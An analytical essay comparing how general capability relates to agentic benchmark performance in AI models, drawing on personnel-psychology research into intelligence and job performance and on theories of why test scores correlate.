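Some increase in consistency follows from higher accuracy alone. If a model has the same chance p of solving every task, two runs on a task will both succeed or both fail with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is 51% when p = 0.56 and 79% when p = 0.88.

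OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, where models work out how a compiled program functions without its source code, allow a rough comparison. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives these figures:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 0.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 0.89 |

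If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would solve 96% of them at least once in four independent attempts. It actually solved 68.7%, so most of its failures were on tasks it failed every time. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 showed the same pattern.

The last column estimates how often each model succeeds on tasks it can solve. Both values are a little too high, because the calculation includes only tasks the model solved at least once. The estimate rose eight points from Sol to Astra, while single-attempt accuracy rose 32. Most of Astra's improvement therefore came from solving new tasks, and a smaller part from solving the same tasks more reliably. Consistency rose with accuracy, but this comparison covers only one benchmark and two models from one developer.

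A model's consistency figure is hard to interpret without its average accuracy. IBTimes UK reports that on AA-AnalystAgent, a test using real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts at each. Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once. To detect a separate reliability skill, researchers would have to compare models with the same average accuracy on the same tasks.

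### Whether departures recur

Several generations of Claude models have had an advantage in software engineering, but their weakness on knowledge tests did not last. In December 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 12 points below Gemini 3 Pro and nine below GPT-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). By September 2026, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by almost eight points on the version of HLE that allows tools, and in November Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first on HLE-Diamond, a newer version of the exam.

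OpenAI's leads over Claude shrank between September and November. On Terminal-Bench Science, Astra's lead fell from 12.0 points to 3.8, and on AutomationBench it fell from 10.0 to 1.0. The November figures come from OpenAI's own table, and OpenAI has no reason to understate its lead. A gap that shrinks this much after one new release from each company looks more like a temporary difference in training than a lasting trait.

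The Astra models' weakness in software engineering is more likely to be a lasting departure from their general scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 68% on DeepSWE in Artificial Analysis's Codex runs, four points below the generally weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 professional tasks but found it bad at software engineering. According to thezvi, Every, a media company that tried the model on its own work, found that it stopped too soon when building complete programs.

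These three results come from different testers, so they are less likely to be due to chance. However, GDPx has only about 19 tasks in each of its 11 fields, so a score near 50% in one field has a standard error of around 11 points. GPT-6 Astra was ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which also consists largely of work with code, so the weakness seems specific to long software projects.

Benchmarks of professional work don't consistently favor the same model families either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 (10.8%), Fable 5.1 (9.6%) and Opus 5.5 (9.2%) took the top three places on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, where agents prepare tax work from client records. GPT-6 Astra scored 4.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%. The order reversed on the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15% and Fable 5.2 scored 7.2%. Work passes either test only if it meets nearly every requirement, so a small difference in quality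 can double a score. Surge AI also sells training data to AI developers, and OpenAI published the legal comparison.

Gemini's deficit on GDPval did not carry over to AutomationBench, another test of office work. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to TecAdmin's report of Anthropic's own table.

If a single agentic factor had a large effect, most gaps between two models should favour the same model, though chance and quirks of individual tests would reverse some. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra each had sizeable leads over a rival of similar general capability on some tests and sizeable deficits on others. The departures that recur are narrower, such as Claude's in software engineering, and fit several specialised skills better than one agentic skill.

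## General intelligence and job performance in humans

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how well tests of general ability predict job performance. They call the correlation between scores on a hiring test and later job performance the test's validity. They usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings. Squaring the validity gives the share of the variance in performance that the test scores account for.

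### Early estimates and the complexity gradient

The US Employment Service ran 515 studies with its 12-test General Aptitude Test Battery. Hunter and Hunter (1984) drew on these and thousands of other studies in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*. Their headline validity of 0.53 (28% of the variance) is for cognitive tests combined with tests of coordination and dexterity. General cognitive ability alone had an average validity of 0.45 (20%) for job performance and 0.54 (29%) for training success.

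The most widely quoted validity, 0.51 (26% of the variance in job performance), comes from Schmidt and Hunter (1998), *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*. They took it from the Employment Service data for jobs of medium complexity, such as skilled manual and clerical work, which made up 62% of US jobs. If scores and performance are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two applicants would be the better worker about 67% of the time.

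Validity rises with the complexity of the job. The last column below removes a correction for range restriction that later researchers disputed, assuming the same correction at every level:

| Type of job | Published validity | Without the range-restriction correction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.58 (34%) | 0.43 (19%) |
| Complex technical | 0.56 (31%) | 0.41 (17%) |
| Medium complexity | 0.51 (26%) | 0.37 (14%) |
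| Semi-skilled | 0.40 (16%) | 0.28 (8%) |
| Unskilled | 0.23 (5%) | 0.16 (2%) |

The correlation between general intelligence and job performance still rises with job complexity without the correction. The rise may be steeper than the table shows, because supervisors agree less about performance in complex jobs, which lowers the correlations there.

Coordination and dexterity show the opposite pattern from cognitive ability. In an older collection of studies that Hunter and Hunter reanalysed, these skills had a validity of 0.44 for vehicle operators (19% of the variance in job performance) and 0.26 for managers (7%). Cognitive ability had a validity of 0.28 for vehicle operators (8%) and 0.53 for managers (28%).

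### The dispute over range restriction

For medium-complexity jobs, researchers observed a correlation of 0.28, which explains 8% of the variance. Two corrections raised it to 0.51. The first allows for unreliable ratings. If two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at 0.60, dividing 0.28 by √0.60 removes the effect of their disagreement and gives 0.36 (13%). The second allows for range restriction, since test scores within a job had only 0.67 times the spread found across the workforce. This correction raised the correlation to 0.51 (26%), so half of the variance explained by the headline figure depends on it.

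In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rejected the standard correction for range restriction, which assumes that people who are hired vary less in ability than applicants do. In most of the studies, researchers tested people who already had the job. Employers had hired them on some other basis, such as an interview, so hiring could narrow the range of ability only to the extent that ability correlated with that basis.

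Suppose an employer hires the better half of applicants by interview. The spread of interview scores among those hired falls to 0.60 times its original value. If interview scores and ability correlate at 0.50, the spread of ability falls only to

√(1 − 0.50² × (1 − 0.60²)) = 0.92

times its original value, which justifies raising the validity by at most 9%. The Employment Service correction raised it by 42%. According to Sackett and colleagues, this would require a correlation of at least 0.80 between ability and whatever employers had used to choose their staff. The highest correlations they could find between ability and other selection methods were about 0.50.

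They recalculated the validity from the 515 studies, 264 later ones by the Employment Service, and two European meta-analyses, covering nearly 89,000 people in all, and got 0.31 (10% of the variance). Of the 0.20 drop from 0.51, 0.15 comes from leaving out the correction for range restriction, 0.04 from averaging over all jobs instead of only medium-complexity ones, and 0.01 from adding the other studies. If they assume less reliable ratings and the largest range restriction they considered plausible, the estimate rises to 0.36 (13%).

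*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) replies that a lack of information about range restriction doesn't mean there was none. It reports that the spread of scores among employees is typically about 0.70 times the unrestricted value for cognitive tests and 0.90 times for personality tests. It adds that studies of current employees and applicants find similar validities, which suggests that range restriction affects both about equally. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites validities from one large meta-analysis of 0.21 (4% of variance) for employees and 0.23 (5%) for applicants. But similar validities could also mean that range restriction is small in both kinds of study.

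As a compromise, Oh and colleagues propose using the spread of ability among applicants across the workforce, reduced by about 10% because applicants for any one job differ less. This would change the ratio in the Employment Service figures from 0.67 to 0.74. The estimate for all jobs would then rise from 0.32 to about 0.41 (17%), roughly midway between the two sides. This estimate is rough because the original workforce figure came from people already in jobs.

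The disagreement is partly about which group the validity estimate should describe. Cucina and Hayes note that employment offices used the test battery for career guidance, so the relevant group was the whole workforce. An employer choosing among applicants for one job needs to know how well the test separates those applicants. Because they are more alike than the workforce as a whole, the test can have a lower validity for hiring than for career guidance.

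In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues say they support correcting for range restriction when the necessary information exists, but object to applying the correction to studies that don't report how employers originally chose their staff. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, they argue that a correction derived from studies of applicants cannot simply be applied to studies of employees.

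Validity is even lower in more recent data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The observed validity was 0.16 (3% of the variance in performance), and the corrected validity was 0.22 (5%). At 0.22, the higher-scoring of two applicants would be the better worker about 57% of the time. Cucina and Hayes find this decline paradoxical because jobs have become more complex, and validity should rise with complexity.

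### Ratings and hands-on tests

Supervisors' ratings may understate how much ability contributes to job performance. Cucina and Hayes compared ratings with hands-on tests, in which workers perform parts of their job under observation. General ability correlated 0.27 with ratings (7% of variance) and 0.49 with hands-on tests (24%). Neither figure is corrected for range restriction, so the dispute over that correction cannot explain the gap.

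They cite a larger contrast from the US Army's Project A, where ability correlated at 0.15 (2% of variance) with a ratings factor and 0.65 (42%) with general soldiering proficiency, after correction for range restriction. But this comparison exaggerates the contrast between ratings and actual work, because the ratings factor captures only what is specific to ratings and the proficiency measure includes written tests of knowledge.

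Sackett and colleagues object that hands-on tests measure the best that people can do, while employers care about what they usually do. Cucina and Hayes answer that personality correlated 0.26 with soldiers' technical proficiency (7% of the variance) and 0.18 with the ratings factor (3%). If the proficiency measure captured only maximum effort, personality should have predicted it less well. Still, hands-on tests and measures of usual performance are not interchangeable, because a worker can pass a test and do the job poorly on an ordinary day.

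### Job knowledge as a mediator

Ability seems to improve job performance largely by helping people learn the job. Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, used path analysis, which assumes a causal order and divides a correlation into direct and indirect effects. In civilian jobs, the correlation was 0.80 (64% of variance shared) both between ability and job knowledge and between job knowledge and performance. If ability affected performance only through job knowledge, ability and performance would correlate at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 (41% of variance shared).

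An earlier path analysis by Hunter (1983), covering 14 studies, supported a model in which job knowledge also affects supervisors' ratings directly. The psychologist Robert Guion commented that the model was incomplete.

The share of the effect that runs through knowledge depends on the disputed corrections. Schmidt and Hunter take a correlation of 0.48 (23%) between ability and job knowledge from their 1986 work with Outerbridge, and give job knowledge tests a validity of 0.48 (23%). With a validity of 0.51 for ability, its direct effect is

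(0.51 − 0.48 × 0.48) / (1 − 0.48²) = 0.36

and the remaining 0.15, or 29% of the total, runs through knowledge. Sackett and colleagues estimate validities of 0.31 for ability and 0.40 (16%) for job knowledge. With the same correlation between the two, the direct effect is 0.15, and about half of the total runs through knowledge. A lower estimate for ability therefore makes knowledge look more important as a link.

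These calculations combine correlations from different groups of workers, and errors in knowledge tests make the indirect effect look smaller than it is. Neither calculation rules out a direct effect of ability on performance. Cucina and Hayes found a correlation of 0.50 (25% shared variance) between ability and job knowledge across 11 studies, so an employer who uses only a knowledge test still selects partly on ability.

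### Narrow abilities and personality

*General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) reports that general ability predicts job performance better than any other ability or personality trait. A narrower ability could still improve the prediction when added to a general score, but earlier research mostly found little improvement. Critics respond that this research concentrated on narrow abilities that correlate highly with the general one and so added little new information.

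An example with invented correlations shows how much this matters. Suppose a general test and a narrow test each have a validity v of 0.31 and correlate with each other at c. Together they explain

2v² / (1 + c)

of the variance in performance. If c = 0.80, that is 11%, hardly more than the 10% that either test explains alone. If c = 0.40, it is 14%. A study that includes only narrow tests close to the general one would therefore find almost no gain, even if other narrow abilities were useful.

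Adding measures of coordination and dexterity to cognitive ability can greatly improve predictions of performance in some jobs. In Hunter and Hunter's reanalysis, it raised the validity for vehicle operators from 0.28 (8% of the variance in performance) to 0.46 (21%). For managers, validity stayed at 0.53 (28%), so an average over all jobs would hide the difference.

Personality traits can improve predictions of job performance because they are largely unrelated to ability. Schmidt and Hunter gave conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and dependable, a validity of 0.31 (10% of variance explained) and a correlation of zero with general ability. Together, the two had a validity of 0.60 (36%). Sackett and colleagues' lower estimates of 0.31 for ability and 0.19 (4%) for conscientiousness would give a combined validity of 0.36 (13%). In both cases, adding conscientiousness raises the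 explained variance by more than a third.

The validity of conscientiousness also depends on the wording of the personality test, and was 0.25 (6%) when the test asked about behaviour at work instead of behaviour in general. Integrity tests, which employers use to predict problems such as theft, had a validity of 0.31 (10%), equal to that of general ability. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, had the highest validity in the revised ranking, at 0.42 (18%). However, an interview is a method and not a trait, and can assess ability, knowledge and personality at once.

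### What carries over to AI agents

Several writers on language models draw on research into human intelligence. Ilić and Gignac chose benchmarks to match that field's categories of ability, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted tests of memory and rule-switching, and Krakauer calls his first component G. They use the analogy to interpret how test scores vary together. Zhu's study is designed more like a validity study, with benchmarks of professional work in place of job performance.

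General scores predict complex work imperfectly in both humans and language models, but the correlations can't be compared directly. Zhu's plain average explained 77% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, a correlation of about 0.88, although some of the predictors were agentic. If the spread of general scores fell to 30% of its original value, as it might among leading models, the correlation would fall to about 0.49, or 24% of the variance. That is close to the older human figure of 0.51, but only by coincidence. The higher correlation across all models is therefore not evidence that agentic work depends more on general capability than human work does.

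Range restriction is easier to handle in language model research than in personnel research. Employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed, but researchers can run weak models on an agentic benchmark and directly measure the correlation across a wider range of ability. This fails only when the weak models all score close to zero.

Personnel research also shows how small samples can make skills look more specialised than they are. Studies typically had about 68 workers, so their estimates of a test's validity varied partly by chance, but until the 1970s many psychologists attributed the variation to subtle differences between workplaces. Hunter and Hunter note that if a test had a true validity of 0.11 (1%) everywhere, about 16% of studies of that size would find a negative correlation. Comparisons of agentic benchmarks often use 10 to 15 models, so their correlations vary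 even more by chance. However, Sackett and colleagues estimate that the true validity of ability tests does vary across settings, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

The complexity gradient has no clear counterpart in language models so far. If general capability mattered more for complex work, agentic benchmarks should load more heavily on the general factor than question-answering benchmarks. They did not in Haznitrama and colleagues' table or in Epoch AI's component analysis. Scores near zero and differences between harnesses could hide a gradient, so this is only weak evidence against one.

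General capability could improve a model's agentic performance through specific knowledge, possibly of programming, much as general intelligence improves people's job performance through job knowledge. But a person with high ability learns the job through training and experience, while a developer can add specialised knowledge to a model directly. Researchers can also test the link in models by changing how the models are trained, as Ritchie and colleagues did, whereas the human path analyses had to infer causes from correlations.

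### Where the analogy breaks down

A few developers decide which language models to build and release, and they adjust their methods in response to benchmark results, so the models are not a random sample of a population. A validity coefficient calculated from this year's models may therefore not hold for next year's. Human samples have problems too, but the workers in a study are separate people who developed their abilities largely independently.

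Models also come in related families, so ten versions from one developer provide much less evidence than ten workers. Zhu's main analysis used 96 configurations, while the revised human estimate used data from nearly 89,000 people. Even if the two correlations were equal, the one for models would be far less certain.

Developers train models on material similar to the benchmark questions, and sometimes on the questions themselves. A benchmark may therefore be more like a job knowledge test than a test of general ability. Sackett and colleagues estimate that job knowledge tests correlate with job performance at 0.40 (16% of the variance) and work samples, which are trial versions of the job, at 0.33 (11%). Both correlations are slightly higher than the one for ability tests. So a benchmark can predict agentic success well without measuring anything like human general intelligence.

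Job ratings and automatic scores contain different errors. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.60, even a perfect measure of true performance would correlate with one supervisor's rating at only √0.60 = 0.77 (60% of the variance). Automatic scores can have much less random error, as AgentHop's do, and this alone would make correlations higher for models than for people. But automatic scores can omit things a supervisor would notice, such as whether a worker misunderstood the goal or left problems for colleagues to fix.

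Conscientiousness has no settled equivalent in models. One candidate is persistence, which varied widely between models on GDPval-AA, but it depends on a model's effort setting and harness as well as its training. To test whether persistence works like conscientiousness, researchers would need to measure it under fixed settings on one set of tasks, then check whether it improves predictions of success on another set beyond what a general score predicts.

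## Explanations of why benchmark scores rise together

A general factor describes how scores vary together without identifying the cause. Models might share one underlying ability, benchmarks might draw on overlapping skills, or skills might strengthen one another during training. Developers might also improve many unrelated skills at once. These explanations lead to different expectations about agentic tasks, especially about whether progress on other tasks will carry over to them.

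### One underlying ability

On the common-cause account, every benchmark measures the same ability, with some noise. Larger models and better training raise this ability, so agentic scores rise along with question-answering scores. Of two models, the one with the higher general score should then be the better agent, apart from noise and differences between harnesses.

Model size gives this account some support that human studies cannot offer because, as Kearns points out, human populations have no scaling laws. Among 577 models, Ilić and Gignac found that parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor and at only 0.11 with their smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Size seems to act mostly on what the tests have in common, though the rank correlations were closer, at 0.62 and 0.42. But size could raise scores together without a common ability, since a larger network might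 store more facts and, separately, learn more programming patterns.

Test scores also correlate more strongly in models than in people. The average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's data was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human test batteries. Some of the gap arises because their benchmarks were more reliable, with a median reliability of 0.97 compared with an average of 0.88 for the subtests of a standard human battery. Dividing the correlations by these reliabilities gives 0.75 for models and 0.51 to 0.57 for people, so most of the gap remains. Ilić and Gignac add that their benchmarks were less varied than human batteries, with no spatial tests, which would also raise the correlations.

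Uneven progress is harder to explain with a single ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 27 points and GPT-5 57 points across ten areas of human cognition worth 10 points each. Mathematics rose from 4 to 10 and reasoning from 0 to 7, but storing new long-term memories stayed at 0. A single ability could produce this pattern if memory tasks were far harder than the rest. It is at least as plausible that both models lacked a separate capacity that long agentic tasks often need.

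Defenders of a general ability can reasonably reply that narrower abilities may exist beneath it, as most theories of human intelligence allow. If so, a general ability alone would not guarantee agentic success.

### Overlapping skills

In 1914 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear when no general ability exists. Suppose that there are 1,000 independent skills, that each test uses a random 600 of them, and that a score is the sum of the skills used. Two tests will share about 360 skills. If all the skills vary equally, the correlation between the tests is

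r = 360 / √(600 × 600) = 0.6

More generally, Tredoux (2025) explains in *A gaggle of g's* that tests using fractions p₁ and p₂ of the skills correlate at √(p₁p₂). Any four such tests satisfy Spearman's condition of equal products, because each product of correlations equals √(p₁p₂p₃p₄). An analyst would find one factor, on which a test using a fraction p of the skills has a loading of √p.

*g, a Statistical Myth* (Shalizi, 2007) simulated 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities. Each test used a random selection from 500 shared abilities, plus others of its own. Across 1,000 simulated people, one factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and the data passed a standard statistical test for a single factor (p = 0.71). Over 1,000 repetitions with new selections, one factor accounted for 29% of the variance on average.

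A single factor does not fit the correlations among real intelligence tests, and Shalizi counts this as the main problem with Thomson's model. A one-factor model also fitted Ilić and Gignac's language model data poorly, with a fit index of 0.81, below their minimum of 0.95. The poor fit counts equally against a single common cause, which predicts the same correlations as Thomson's model. To match the data, both explanations need to include narrower groups of skills.

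Such groups arise easily if the skills each test uses aren't a random sample. Suppose every agentic test uses the same 100 extra skills for working over many steps, in addition to its 600 random ones. Two agentic tests then correlate at 460/700 ≈ 0.66, while an agentic test and a question-answering test correlate at 360/√(600 × 700) ≈ 0.56.

On Thomson's account, tests that use more skills should also have higher loadings. An agentic task that involves reading files, writing code and checking results presumably uses more skills than a quiz does. If it used 90% of all the skills, its loading would be 0.95. In Haznitrama and colleagues' table, though, the two agentic tests had loadings of about 0.82, while GPQA Diamond, which covers only science questions, had a loading of 0.94. Harness problems might explain the shortfall, since random noise making up a quarter of the variance would be enough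 to lower 0.95 to 0.82. Still, the psychologists Jensen and Eysenck raised a similar objection to Thomson, pointing out that some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, according to *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006).

Tredoux argues that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to explain away. A skill that can help on any test is already a small piece of general ability, and the fraction of skills a test uses is just another name for its loading on the general factor. The algebra supports this argument, but the two accounts still differ in practice. Thomson's skills are independent, so a developer could train some of them without changing the rest. This difference shrinks as correlations between benchmarks rise. An average correlation of 0.73 would require a typical benchmark to use about 73% of all skills, so it would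 be hard to improve one benchmark without improving the others.

Another of Tredoux's objections applies directly to agentic work. Thomson's model treats skills as adding up independently, as if they could all be applied to a problem at once, but a complex problem has steps that depend on earlier steps, and something has to put them in order. Tredoux considers this coordination part of general intelligence. It could equally be a separate skill that agentic tasks require and single questions mostly don't.

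### Skills that reinforce one another

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism. They compare the mind to a lake, where clean water, more fish and more plant species may occur together because each helps the others, even if no single quality of the lake causes them all. Similarly, in children, a better short-term memory helps with learning strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient.

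In their model, each skill i has a level xᵢ that grows according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ sets the speed of growth, Kᵢ is the limit the skill would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from each other skill j. Growth stops when xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus all the help, Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. With 16 skills and every M set to 0.05, solving these equations gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

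The limits vary independently from person to person, but their sum contributes to every skill. If the limits vary equally, any two skills correlate at 1.04/2.04 = 0.51. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and found correlations close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. The sum is not an ability in its own right, since one person may have a high sum because of good memory and another because of good language skills.

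In the simulation, skills stayed positively correlated even when about a fifth of the interactions between them were harmful. When skills helped others in their own group more than those in other groups (0.08 against 0.02), the simulation produced four group factors beneath a general one. An agentic group factor could form in the same way if planning, tool use and error correction helped one another more than they helped other skills.

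The theory describes child development, and language models learn differently. But practice in programming might improve a model's planning, and better planning might let it learn from harder programming tasks. In the theory, skills start out undeveloped and uncorrelated, so if it applies to language models, correlations between their test scores should grow during training. Researchers could check this by training many small models on different mixtures of data and testing them at regular intervals during training. They would have to use easy tests, since scores near zero also produce low correlations.

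### Deep and contingent worlds

When he described the "Claudiness" component, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI raised the possibility that scores rise together because developers invest in many abilities in parallel. In what he calls the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes completely separate work. Developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

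If developers invest in each skill separately, benchmark scores could still rise together because newer models have improved at every skill. If release date alone produced the general factor, the correlations should vanish among models released at the same time. Much of the factor remained after Zhu corrected for release date, which counts against this simple explanation. However, a developer with more money can improve every skill further than its rivals can in the same month, so separate investments could also produce a general factor among models released together.

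Burnham finds precedents for both narrow and general capability. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

He leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised data, such as training environments for particular industries, may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy this data if general progress brought the same skills anyway. He concedes that training in those environments might itself generalise widely, in which case the spending would also be compatible with the deep world.

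Claude's shortfall in mathematics has since narrowed. On the contingent reading, this is presumably because Anthropic worked specifically on mathematics, while on the deep reading the shortfall was only a temporary imbalance. The narrowing doesn't favour either reading without information about how Anthropic trained the later models.

The two explanations differ in what they imply about the cost of improving agents. If the deep explanation is right, models that get better at answering questions also get better at agentic work. If the contingent explanation is right, developers have to pay for each agentic improvement, and progress would stall on any kind of task they neglect. Burnham expects broad progress to continue in either case as long as developers can afford the data and computation.

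### Four causes of the same correlations

All four explanations can produce exactly the same table of correlations. In the examples below, every pair of tests correlates at 0.6, so factor analysis gives the same result each time. The explanations differ in what happens when a developer trains a model for one test:

| Explanation | Source of the 0.6 correlation | Gain on a second test per point gained on the first |
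|---|---|---|
| One ability | Each test loads at 0.77 on the ability | 1 point |
| Overlapping skills | Each test uses a random 60% of skills | 0.6 points |
| Mutual reinforcement | 16 skills help one another with strength 0.053 | 0.2 points |
| Parallel investment | Each test correlates at 0.77 with release date | 0 points |

The last column assumes all the tests have the same spread of scores. It also assumes that training raises the single ability in the first row, all the skills behind the first test in the second row, and the limit on one skill in the third row. Real training could do something in between.

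*Measuring mental capacity* fits a modern version of Thomson's model, building on the one Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) proposed in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. It also finds the model statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two models give very different accounts of how the brain works. Mutualism matches a factor model exactly only for some patterns of help between skills. If skills helped one another in a circle, for example, no factor model would be equivalent.

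Information beyond the correlations might help distinguish a model with few factors from Thomson's model of many skills. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi observes that a model with few factors confines the expected scores to a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors, while Thomson's model imposes no such limit. He offers this only as an idea for a test, and noise in real data would make the surface harder to detect.

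### Training one skill and measuring the rest

Training experiments test the last column of the table directly. Ritchie and colleagues found that training on office tasks improved software repair, which is evidence against completely separate skills. In *Hybrid-Gym*, however, even training on stand-alone programs transferred poorly to software repair. If all training raised one ability, both kinds of training should have helped.

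The overlapping-skills explanation fits this pattern best. Office work and software repair both require a model to keep track of a goal through many steps, while writing a short program does not. But the two experiments used different models and tests. A stronger experiment would train each copy of one model on a different skill, then measure every skill in every copy. The ratio of the gains would help distinguish the explanations, especially for pairs of tasks with little obvious overlap.

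### Intelligence or achievement

A general factor could also reflect how much a model has learned rather than how well it handles new problems. Ilić and Gignac leave this question open, so they call their factor "artificial general ability". Gignac and Szodorai had argued earlier that intelligence tests must be novel and that language models, because of their training, may show achievement more than intelligence.

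The distinction goes back to Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that IBM had built it for that one game. He proposed a new set of IQ tests with two levels. At the first level, developers could add data and algorithms after seeing the tests. At the second, the system would have to organise itself using only what its developers had already programmed.

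Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models partly meet the harder standard for intelligence, since developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. But they also note that models have trouble generalising and make errors on problems that most people find easy, which counts against this view. Intelligence and learning both predict positive correlations among familiar tests, and even the school marks in Spearman's original table measured what the boys had learned.

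The difference should appear on tasks unlike anything in training. An agent that relies on achievement would do well in familiar software and office settings but fail in unfamiliar ones. Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. A high correlation would be evidence for the deep world.

He sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks that leading models do badly on also get more attention, which would make unfamiliar tests look less related to general capability than they are. ARC-AGI-3 is an obvious candidate among agentic tests, though researchers would need to run every model in the same harness.

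### Rating what tasks require

In the ADeLe project, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues defined abilities in advance instead of inferring them from correlations, then rated how much of each ability a question requires (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025). The ratings describe what a fully competent solver would need (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026), so they stay the same whichever models take the test.

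The ADeLe Team gives this as the main advantage over factor analysis, which misses any ability that nearly all or almost none of the sampled models have. One example is long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. The team also argues that models' performance is too uneven for them to have only one to three abilities. This goes too far, because the number of factors is the number of ways models differ, not the number of abilities they have.

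The 18 scales cover abilities such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. Rating 14 benchmarks on these scales showed that benchmarks often don't measure what their designers intended. For nine of the 14, none of the intended abilities were among those measured. A benchmark's name is therefore a poor guide to the abilities it tests, and benchmarks with different names may overlap more than they appear to.

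The researchers then predicted whether each of 15 models would answer a given question correctly. They measured accuracy by how often a question the model got right had been given a higher probability of success than one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.50. The average was 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from unfamiliar tasks. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.88 and 0.85. The small drop suggests the scales capture something that carries over between tasks.

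The ADeLe Team reports that predictions from many scales are substantially better than predictions from one. That alone is not evidence against a general ability. If physics questions were harder than history questions for every model, a physics scale would improve the predictions even if all the models ranked in the same order on both subjects. A more direct test would compare models' success rates as the demands on each scale rise. If there is a single ability, a model that can handle higher demands than another on one scale should do so on all 18.

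The 15 models are from 2025 or earlier, and the team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since. One scale, Volume, already estimates how long a task would take a person, much like METR's time horizon, and it was among the most predictive. Researchers could rate agentic tasks on all 18 scales and compare long tasks with short ones that have the same ratings on the other 17. If agents failed the long tasks more often than those 17 ratings predicted, working over many steps would require something those scales don't measure.
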